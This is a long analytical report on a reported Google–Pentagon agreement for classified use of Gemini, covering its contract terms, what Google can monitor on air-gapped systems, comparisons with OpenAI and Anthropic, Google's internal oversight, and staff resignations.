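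## The reported contract terms: can Google refuse or see a military use?

The reported terms of the April agreement support Kirsch's claim that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI. He is probably also right that Google knows little about those uses, but that depends on where the Pentagon runs Gemini and who operates the machines, which neither side has disclosed.

### Where the reported terms come from

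Google and the Pentagon have not published the agreement. Most of its known wording comes from The Information's reports on the negotiations and the signing, which relied on anonymous sources. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single source, and Google has never confirmed the specific terms of its AI work for the Pentagon.

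Other evidence supports the phrase. A separate source told Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use", and the Pentagon used similar words in its announcement. The terms on a veto and on safety filters have weaker support because other outlets took them from The Information. Google is not reported to have disputed these terms.

Google has confirmed that it amended an existing contract and that the deal includes API access. *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google spokesperson Jenn Crider also said the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Her words closely match the reported contract language, but she described a shared view, not a duty the Pentagon had accepted.

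It is unclear which contract Google amended. Abdullahi identified it as a $200 million contract that already covered Gemini on unclassified systems. Google Cloud had announced that contract before the end of October 2025. But a Google spokesperson cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* called the deal an extension of an agreement from November. An amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract in force, so the older contract may contain unreported terms on monitoring or termination.

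The Pentagon has disclosed even less about the terms. Its 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as suppliers of AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. It covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. It does not mention vetoes, filters or forbidden uses.

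It is also poor evidence that all eight companies accepted the same terms. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already on contract while others were still settling the details.

### What "lawful" allows and who decides

The phrase "any lawful government purpose" doesn't limit the Pentagon to listed tasks, so it may use Gemini to translate a manual, plan an operation or help choose targets, as long as the law allows it. Google accepted a demand that had become standard. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

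The government's own lawyers would decide first whether a use is lawful. A court could overrule them, but only if someone brought a case, and people rarely sue over secret programmes. From 2006 the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with a secret court's approval, under a law it believed allowed this. A leak revealed the programme to the public in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. A supplier bound to serve "any lawful purpose" would probably have had no contractual reason to object before that ruling.

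American authorities can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. Legal experts consider this lawful now, despite constitutional and statutory limits on searches, but told Nolan it could amount in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out one of the uses that worried Google's staff most.

### The language on surveillance and weapons

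In the fullest version, which Abdullahi took from The Information, the parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for domestic mass surveillance and "should not" serve that purpose. The clause treats autonomous weapons, "including target selection", in the same way, and adds the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Google proposed this language during the negotiations, according to The Information, so it tried to get some limit into the contract. No report includes Google's opening draft, so it is unclear whether the company first asked for a firm prohibition and settled for less.

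The clause's wording, "should not", more often expresses an expectation than a prohibition, which contracts usually create with "shall not" or "may not". If the Pentagon ignored a prohibition, it would be in breach, and Google could seek a remedy such as ending the contract. The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" has no legal weight. On his reading, the clause discourages such uses, but they would not breach the contract.

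Bullock's reading is the most natural, though a court might not adopt it. "The parties agree" comes before the phrase, so Google could argue that they made a real commitment. The reported clause denying Google a veto would weaken that argument. Even if Google won, the court probably couldn't order the government to stop what it is doing. Companies that sue the US government over a contract can usually get only money.

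The other words in the clause are also permissive. "Domestic" excludes people outside the United States, including most of Kirsch's colleagues in London. It is also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies only to the weapons or also to the surveillance. If it applies to both, the clause would not cover mass surveillance that a human properly supervised.

"Appropriate" oversight also does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire, as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not always require someone to approve each strike. Even when someone does, the review may be a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants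 Congress to require at least five seconds for human review, Axios reported, because an operator with less time may accept whatever the machine recommends.

### No veto, and a duty to adjust the filters

According to The Information, the agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Under this clause, Google could not use the agreement to stop a lawful operation that its managers thought was wrong. The clause is the best evidence for Kirsch's claim about control.

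The word "lawful" leaves Google some room to object to an illegal use, but Google would have to learn of the use and then persuade someone that the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong. Google may still have rights under other terms, such as a right to end the contract, but no report mentions one.

Google can still decline to build something new. It withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, officially because it lacked the resources. The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had seen records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Kirsch's claim would be too broad if he meant that Google can never refuse the Pentagon anything. But the power to decline projects gives Google little control over a general-purpose model it has already supplied, because an officer who wants Gemini to rank possible targets may need only a new prompt.

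The agreement also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. There are ordinary reasons for such a term. A filter that blocks questions about explosives would get in the way of a bomb-disposal team, and one that blocks malicious code could hinder analysts studying an enemy's malware.

Bullock told Nolan that the duty goes further, and that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful it wants to do. That may be right, but the reported wording is "adjust", and Google could argue that loosening a filter is enough. It is also unclear whether the duty covers only settings and added software, or also refusals that Google trained into the model. Changing those refusals could require Google to train a special version of Gemini.

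The filter term may matter more than the missing veto. A filter can block a request even when nobody at Google is watching, which makes it especially useful on a classified network. Under the reported terms, Google must help weaken the filters when the Pentagon asks. Google would learn something from these requests about what the Pentagon wanted to do, unless the Pentagon could change the settings itself.

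### What Google could learn from one request

The technical set-up greatly affects what Google can see. Suppose an analyst has a file of phone locations that the government bought from a data broker. She asks Gemini to list every phone that appeared at three protests in one American city and to work out where each owner probably lives.

On Google's ordinary cloud, the request would go through the checks that Google Cloud describes in its documentation on abuse monitoring:

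1. Gemini receives the request on Google's servers, and automated software checks it for signs of abuse. If the software finds nothing suspicious, no one at Google looks further. A dry request to sort location data might well pass.
2. If the software flags the request, Google may store it for up to 90 days. The customer's own encryption keys do not protect this log, so Google can read it.
3. An authorised Google employee may read the request and ask the customer to explain it. Google can suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse is severe or continues.

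Google would hold the log, so it could see what the analyst asked and cut off her organisation's access. But by default, Google does not apply this logging and human review to customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that large organisations often sign. The Pentagon has its own contract with Google, so it could have a similar exemption even on a connected system.

Google monitors the use of some models more closely. It keeps logs of all requests and answers for up to 30 days for the most advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models on its cloud, and some customers may be unable to opt out. How much a supplier sees therefore depends partly on what it insists on.

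An air-gapped system changes the route. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that the product needs no connection to Google's cloud and that customers bring in the software on a portable storage device. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which the company last reviewed a week before it signed the April agreement, includes two Gemini models and audit logging at the secret level. There, the same request would go as follows:

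1. The analyst's request goes to a copy of Gemini on machines inside the closed network. It does not pass through the monitoring on Google's ordinary cloud. Google could install similar software locally, but any alert would stay inside the network too.
2. The system records the activity. The logs show "who did what, where, and when", according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs overview*. They would probably show that the analyst's account had used Gemini at a certain time, but Google does not promise there that they include the text of her request.
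3. The people who run the system can read the logs. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* gives this task to infrastructure operators, who maintain the machines, and platform administrators, who manage users and access.
4. Anyone who wanted to warn Google's managers would have to take the information out of the network. Secrecy rules would normally forbid this unless the recipient had a clearance and needed to know.

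How much Google could see would depend largely on who does the jobs in the third step. A customer can run the system itself or have a trusted partner run it, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*. Google can also run it. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025), the statement announcing the secret-level authorisation, describes a platform "physically located and managed by Google" that can operate in Google's data centres or at forward military sites.

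If Google employees with clearances operate the system, a few people at the company might see much of what the military does with it. They could not freely tell colleagues without clearances, who probably include most of the London staff. If military personnel operate it, Google might learn from billing records how much the Pentagon used Gemini, but not what for.

Google also sells a portable version, which can stay disconnected indefinitely. Pentagon customers have sole custody of its hardware and data, according to Google Cloud's security guidance. But in 2025 Palmer listed mainly speech recognition, translation and reading text from images as its AI services. She listed Gemini only for the larger system, so the portable device is weak evidence about how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

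An air gap also prevents Google from remotely changing a filter or switching off a model after supplying it. Google could withhold later versions, but the Pentagon would still have a working model.

No public source establishes which system the Pentagon uses under the April agreement. It could use several, since its announcement covers two levels of classified network. Google's statement that the deal includes API access does not settle the question, because software that sends requests through an API can be in the same building as the model. For example, Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version that customers run on their own hardware and reach through a local API.

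It is also unclear whether Google receives any reports of use, how long the Pentagon keeps the logs, and which filters remain active. By May, 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil and written tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the Pentagon's announcement. Even if Google had full access, no team could read a comparable number of classified requests by hand, so Google would still depend on software to find the worrying ones.

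Kirsch was therefore sensible to hedge. Google probably sees much less of the Pentagon's classified work than of ordinary commercial use, and may see almost nothing.

### What OpenAI obtained

OpenAI's agreement is the most useful comparison because the company has published some of the wording. It released *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) at the end of February and added stronger language on surveillance two days later, after criticism from customers and its own staff.

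| Term | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" | "Shall not" if intentional, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight; covers target selection | "Will not" direct them where law or policy requires human control |
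| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| Where the model runs | Not reported | Cloud only |
| Company staff involved | Not reported | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances |
| If the law changes | Not reported | Current standards continue to apply, according to OpenAI |

Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's in most respects. If the analyst in the example were using OpenAI's models, her request would probably violate the contract, which specifically forbids tracking Americans with purchased data. Under Google's terms, the same request would at most be something that "should not" happen. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use its services without a new agreement.

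The comparison on weapons is closer. OpenAI's published clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control, so it adds little to those rules. Google's clause mentions target selection, so it may cover more activities, but it is less binding. OpenAI argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because the model would need to run on the weapon itself. But someone could still use a cloud model to choose a target for a human or another machine to attack.

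OpenAI's terms may also be weaker than they look. OpenAI published only extracts of its contract, and Bullock warned that other parts could undermine them. The word "intentionally" could excuse surveillance as a by-product of another task. Still, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's deal looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That seems right overall, despite the wider wording on targets.

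OpenAI also says it can verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, using software that it runs and updates itself. If this works, a supplier can monitor classified work, and Google may know little partly because of the terms it negotiated, not just because the work is secret. But nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can easily check how well the monitoring works.

### What happened to Anthropic

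Anthropic's contract had firmer limits. It prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion. These limits still allowed much military work. The Decoder reported that Claude had supported Project Maven's target selection in the conflict with Iran.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. Hegseth formalized the supply-chain designation on 3 March, and the order to remove Anthropic's products followed three days later. Google signed the April agreement less than two months after that order, so its leaders knew that Google could face similar penalties if it refused.

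The courts have not settled whether the government may do this. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) dealt with a broader set of measures, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally.

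In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel measure under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to the summary by Krumins (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

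On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands for now, so a company that insists on limits risks further penalties as well as the loss of a contract.

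### Who should decide on military uses

The case for giving Google no veto is strong. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress funds the military, and courts can review what the military does. If Google could forbid a lawful operation, a private company with customers and interests around the world would have a say in national defence, through executives whom voters did not elect and could not remove.

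A veto could also do harm in a war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who approve of a supplier refusing to help with surveillance may feel differently when it refuses to help a country under invasion. Commanders need to know that a system will work when they depend on it, and they can't plan reliably if a chief executive may object to an operation. Makers of aircraft and ammunition do not normally approve each mission.

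OpenAI made a related argument for its own deal, saying that AI companies have to work closely with the democratic process and that the people defending the United States should have the best tools. Many of those tools will do routine work. Abdullahi reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CNBC that Gemini was saving thousands of working hours a week.

A refusal by Google might achieve little. Seven other companies are on the Pentagon's list, and the Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on any single supplier. Palantir's investment in Project Maven has grown to $13 billion since Google left the project, according to The Next Web. Google could reasonably conclude that if it refused, it would lose business and influence, and the military would do the same things with another model.

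This is a good argument against letting Google intervene in operations, but a less convincing defence of the terms it reportedly accepted. A company can set limits before a sale without controlling military operations. The Pentagon can reject those limits and buy elsewhere, and elected officials still decide what the military does. Anthropic had asked for two such limits. The principle that a supplier should not control the government is no reason to require a supplier to sell for every lawful use, or to punish one that declines.

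The comparison between Gemini and an aircraft also has limits. A fighter jet has a fairly narrow purpose, and the air force tests it for that purpose first. Gemini can do many things that nobody tested it for, and its makers may know more than its users about where it fails. The unnamed researcher who told Nolan that Gemini was a general model, not one evaluated for military uses, saw "huge risks" in supplying it for them. Google could give useful advice about those failures only if it knew what the Pentagon was doing.

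Democratic control is also weaker here than supporters of the deal assume. Voters cannot judge a use they never hear about, and Congress has set few specific limits on military AI. A use that is lawful mainly because legislators have not yet dealt with it does not necessarily have public approval. The phone-records programme was more troubling still, because the government's reading of the law turned out to be wrong.

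Google cannot fully defend the filter term by pointing to what OpenAI signed, because OpenAI accepted the lawful-use wording but reportedly kept control of its filters. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It is unclear from the reports whether Google asked for those terms and failed to get them, or never asked.

Independent oversight answers the democratic argument better than a supplier's veto, which would still leave the decision with a private company. Alex Turner recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he proposed limits and oversight of this kind to Google before it signed. On an air-gapped system, staff with security clearances from the Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the military could examine the audit logs without giving Google any say over operations. Neither Google nor the Pentagon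 has disclosed whether anyone outside the military will examine the logs.

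## Google's own oversight and its answer to the criticism

Google has a detailed process for deciding whether a new model is safe to release, but it has published almost nothing about how it oversees military customers once they have a model. Kirsch's criticism of Google's governance is therefore well founded for classified work, but less so for consumer products.

### Google's statements from April to October

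Google's first statement described the April agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, which suggests a modest change, and the terms may not have been new. Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that in late February he told colleagues there, based on press reports, that Google had apparently already accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work and removed some restrictions on its models. If those reports were right, the amendment extended the same terms to classified networks, where Google would find it much harder to learn of misuse. Companies often review an amendment less closely than a new contract, and Google has not disclosed whether anyone reviewed this one separately.

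Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's military work in a memo to staff on 28 April, the day after the signing. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", as quoted in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). But Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 and then pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Scott Kupor, who runs the US government's personnel office, wrote on X that this was a "very different response" from the one in 2018.

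Like Google's spokesperson, Walker endorsed the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons. But he did not directly confirm that Google had signed a contract or explain how the company would check what the Pentagon did on a classified network.

Hassabis offered a different assurance, that the AI Principles had not changed, although Google had removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. According to Turner, Google now asks whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". The 2018 principles included a similar test for projects with a material risk of harm, so Hassabis has a point, but they also listed uses that Google would not pursue however large the benefits, and Google dropped that list.

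Turner objects that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it cannot argue its way out later. The April agreement adds a practical difficulty, because Google cannot compare the benefits and harms of a use it does not know about.

Hassabis and a colleague justified working with governments in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Turner replied that Google could accept this and still supply AI for some military uses while refusing others.

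In October, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, and has channels for employees to raise concerns, EconoTimes reported. This is the most useful of Google's statements because it describes a procedure. It is unclear which policies Google meant, who carries out the reviews, whether the reviewers can block a contract, and what they concluded about the April agreement.

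A contract review also has limited value when the contract lists no uses. Reviewers can judge a proposal for voice-controlled drone swarms because they know what the product is for. Google's withdrawal from that contest suggests that its ethics review can stop a project, which Turner counts in the company's favour. But reviewers of a contract for "any lawful government purpose" can judge only the wording, because the Pentagon chooses the uses later and need not tell Google about them.

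### How Google approves and monitors a model

The fullest public description of Google's wider process is Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the responsibility report that the company issued in February, two months before the April agreement. A new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Google trains the model to follow its content policies and adds safety filters around it.
2. Specialist teams try to make the model misbehave. One of them, which looks for harmful content, ran more than 350 such exercises in 2025.
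3. Google checks whether the model has reached certain thresholds of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattacks, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or in manipulating people.
4. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to release the model. Other reviews cover the applications that Google builds on it.
5. After the release, automated systems and human reviewers look for problems.

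The Pentagon benefits from some of this work. A Gemini model on a classified network has presumably passed the same launch review as the one in Google's phone app, and Google may also have reviewed its air-gapped product as an application. But most of the tests concern people who try to get something harmful out of a model against Google's rules, while a military analyst is an authorised user with the government's approval. Google describes no test of whether Gemini is reliable enough to help rank targets, and no process for deciding whether it should be used for that.

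The reported duty to adjust safety filters creates another gap. The forum approves a model partly because the filters reduce its risks. If Google later loosens them for the Pentagon, the military may be using a version the forum never examined. Google does not say whether such a change needs new approval.

The limits of Google's oversight are clearest in its monitoring after launch. Google writes that it looks for behaviour "that suggests misuse of our consumer products". It also mentions monitoring to improve its models and products in general, which could include those it sells to governments. But its listed sources are user feedback, usage logs, social media and trusted partners. Little of that information would reach Google from a classified network, and none would leave an air-gapped system automatically.

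Google does not mention military or classified customers in the report, although the Pentagon had made Gemini available to its staff two months earlier. Google may have special arrangements for these customers, but it cannot cite the report as evidence that it oversees them.

Google can be much more specific about human oversight when it controls the product. When Gemini acts for someone in the Chrome browser, Google's software makes the person confirm any payment or social media post before it goes ahead. The April agreement reportedly calls for "appropriate" human oversight of autonomous weapons, but that language may not bind the Pentagon.

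### Independence

Google can point to outside assessments of Gemini 3 by Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and to the early access it gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These organisations may find dangers that Google's staff missed or preferred not to look for. But Google invites them and decides what to do with their findings. They also test models, not contracts, so they would normally have had no reason to examine the April agreement.

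Google's AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. It considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Board members are further from daily business than managers and have the authority to question the chief executive. However, the council only makes recommendations, and military contracts are not among the topics Google lists for it. The Launch Review forum can approve a release, but it is part of the laboratory that built the model.

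Independent oversight of military work would need people who could read the contracts and whom Google could not easily replace. Google has not disclosed any such body, and DeepMind's earlier ethics board met only once. Hassabis accepts that AI companies need some outside scrutiny, since he called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

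### The changes of August 2026

Three weeks after that call, Google announced that Hassabis would become chairman and that Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, would take over running it. The company published the messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

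Axios and Nolan both linked the change to Google's commercial difficulties. Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, was months behind a planned June launch, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Axios also mentioned a "groundswell of pushback" from employees, and some of its sources at Google blamed low morale for part of the delay. Neither Axios nor Nolan named the Pentagon deal as the cause, and no source links the change to Kirsch's resignation two months later.

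The man who negotiated DeepMind's original ban on military use no longer runs the laboratory. That may matter less than it seems, because Google signed the April agreement while he was still in charge. As chairman, he may even have more time for safety now that he doesn't also have to get products out. But his influence now depends even more on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listen to him.

Kavukcuoglu has the same conflict of interest that Hassabis had, because he is responsible for delivering Gemini and also runs the laboratory whose forum decides whether each model is ready. In his memo, he wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that the laboratory must work with "absolute intention and velocity". Any executive in his position would want both, but outsiders cannot see how the forum decides when a safety concern threatens to delay a launch.

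Later in August, news emerged that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

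Staff told managers that the move would weaken the team's independence and let it see less of what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to join research groups instead. DIGITIMES also reported concerns inside the company that the team would get worse at identifying risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google's own reasoning in April 2024 supports the worry about access. That month it moved other responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). If being closer helped those teams, the team will probably find its work harder from another part of the company.

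The effect on independence is less certain. Safety staff who report to a model's developers may feel pressure to approve it, and a separate department can protect them from that. Banks separate their risk officers from their traders for the same reason, though those officers don't normally report to the bank's lobbyists. Global affairs has to maintain good relations with governments, some of which buy Google's AI, and its president defended the Pentagon work to staff in April. A safety team that found a fault in a product the government wanted might get little support there.

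The team is not known to have reviewed the April agreement, so the team's transfer affects Gemini's general safety more directly than it affects the Pentagon deal.

### Transparency

Google publishes model cards, which describe how a model works and what it is for, and it released a report on why it considered Gemini 3 safe to release. Outside researchers can compare these documents with their own tests. Google has disclosed far less about its military work. It has kept quiet about the April agreement and has not reported how many public-sector contracts it has reviewed or refused.

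Secrecy only partly explains this. Google could disclose who reviews its contracts, what standards they apply and how often they reject a proposal without revealing anything about operations. It cannot describe a classified operation, and the Pentagon may not want the contract published, but OpenAI was able to publish parts of its own agreement.

By staying silent, Google also withholds evidence in its favour. The public learned about the ethics review of the drone project only because Bloomberg saw internal records. Google may have worried that an open refusal on ethical grounds would anger the Pentagon, as Anthropic's had.

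Other suppliers also know little about some military uses of their models. According to Turner, Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A company more open than Google would still know little about many operations, but its staff and the public could at least judge how it had decided to take part.

### Accountability

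Google names the Launch Review forum as the body responsible for model releases, but it has named no such body for military contracts. Employees may raise concerns, but Google has not said that anyone must respond or that a serious objection can delay signing a contract.

Public promises have not filled this gap. In 2018 Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Google DeepMind itself signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that signatories who stayed after the April agreement should explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or resign. Hassabis could reply that supplying a general-purpose model is not support for such weapons. Nobody can require him to answer, though, and the pledge does not say who would decide whether he had broken it.

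Turner also gives the most detailed account of what happened when an employee used the internal channels. In February he wrote to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, about Google's contracts with US immigration agencies, and received no answer. He then wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts and a body to review them. In early April he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it.

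One of the two referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months. Turner never received an evaluation. Google signed on 27 April, about ten weeks before the Pentagon's 8 July deadline for its AI contractors to accept its wording.

This is only one side of the story, and Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. Policy staff had no obligation to adopt a research scientist's draft, and the Pentagon would probably have rejected much of it. Even so, the episode shows that an employee could raise a concern with the head of the laboratory, as Turner did, and still get no answer on the substance. Other employees may not try, since Wullman reported that staff feared criticising the company could harm their careers.

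Turner's proposed review body would have made Google's leaders somewhat more accountable. It would have had seven seats, two of them for Google Cloud, and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Its advice would have stayed private, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any decision by Google's leaders to overrule it. The leaders could have abolished the body only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved findings.

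Google could still have signed the April agreement under this system, but staff would have learned within a year if the company's leaders had overruled the reviewers. That is a modest demand, and meeting it would not have required Google to reveal anything about military operations.

The proposal still fell short of the independence Kirsch wanted. Turner proposed that Google's chief scientist choose the reviewers because he was relying on Jeff Dean, who then held the post and whom he hoped to persuade to lead the body. Dean left in August to start a company. A less interested successor could have filled the seats with people who never objected.

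## What other Google staff said, and what they were allowed to say

At least three other employees left Google in 2026 and gave its military work as a reason. René Mayrhofer announced his departure in June, Alex Turner published an account of his in July, and Sofia Liguori resigned in October, soon after Kirsch. They back up much of what he said about how Google makes decisions, but they were no better placed than he was to know what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

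Others may have resigned too. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported on 6 August that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the April agreement. That could mean as few as two people, because Turner wrote in July that he knew of only one other, Mayrhofer.

### Three other departures

| Person | Role | Date | Main objections | First-hand knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
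| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | Announced in June; due to leave 31 August | Military work as such; decisions made without debate | Google's management, seen from outside Google DeepMind |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Left after the signing; account published 15 July | No binding limits on weapons or surveillance | Managers' assurances; the handling of his own proposal |
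| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | Stopped work in April; resigned 20 October | US and Israeli military contracts; the AI race | Managers' response to criticism inside her team |

Mayrhofer was a director who worked on the security of Android, Google's operating system for phones. He objected as a pacifist, so stronger oversight of military contracts would probably not have kept him at the company. He also complained that Google's leaders made such decisions without debate, an objection that does not depend on pacifism and is close to Kirsch's. Because Mayrhofer worked outside DeepMind, his complaint suggests that the problem was not limited to the laboratory. There is no sign that he took part in the negotiations with the Pentagon.

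Turner began his campaign after learning that Google sold cloud services to the federal immigration agencies whose officers had killed two people in Minneapolis in January. He widened it in February, when the Pentagon began threatening Anthropic. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he had already ruled out sit-ins, strikes and a mass resignation of engineers as ineffective. He thought Google would care much more about losing a few people it could not replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist.

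Turner wrote the petition to Dean that the New York Times reported in February, and about 250 people signed it. In March, Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, along with 18 people from Google DeepMind, eight of whom Turner had recruited. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already hesitant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven, and the signatures on the brief added to their worries. Google still signed the April agreement about seven weeks after the brief.

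On 17 March, Turner had lunch with Dean and brought the 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts that he had written in his own time. He suggested that Dean lead the review body it described, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, and the policy staff Hassabis named never evaluated it.

Turner's proposal was more permissive than the April staff letter. Its contract language would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. It also provided for audits that respected military secrecy. Turner included some less important terms, such as a right for the review body to take a dispute to Alphabet's board, so that Google could give them up in negotiations. An expert on the use of AI in warfare told him the draft was "actually pretty good" and suggested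 improvements.

Google's leaders had Turner's proposal, with its detailed limits, for nearly four weeks before they signed. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, so his proposal does not prove that Google could have had a much better deal.

Liguori, an Italian physicist, took longer to leave the company. She joined the London laboratory in May 2023 and worked on using AI to send electricity through the power grid more efficiently. She told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, when she joined. She learned more about it while on maternity leave and began to campaign inside the company when she returned in August 2025. She later called her work "building the nice face of the devil", because she thought it made Google look better than it was.

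The April agreement finally convinced her to leave. She had hoped to change Google from inside, but told Breese that she had become too disgusted with the company to stay.

### Where they support Kirsch

Turner gives the most useful evidence on Kirsch's main argument, that Google DeepMind relied on trust where it needed rules. He confirms under his own name what an anonymous researcher had told Transformer about managers' assurances. Throughout March, he writes, senior managers told him that Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He replied with a memo that, as far as he could tell, changed nobody's mind. In it he predicted that they would sign one, citing Google's large share of government contracts and its vague AI Principles.

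The managers may have believed what they told him. If so, they were not being dishonest, but fairly senior people in the laboratory did not know what Google was about to do, and staff still could not rely on what managers told them.

Turner also reports facts that favor Google. He credits it for the drone review and says that one unnamed senior person worked hard to stop the April agreement. A writer who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left these out. Turner was not moving to a competitor either. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published.

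Turner and Kirsch reached much the same view on the AI Principles and the value of a seat at the table. Turner cites *Trust is not Governance* in a footnote and says that Kirsch came to the conclusion independently. But the two men worked in the same laboratory and read the same news, so their agreement carries less weight than it would from two strangers. This matters most for the April contract, because none of the four people who left is known to have worked on it, and they mostly repeat what The Information's sources disclosed about its terms.

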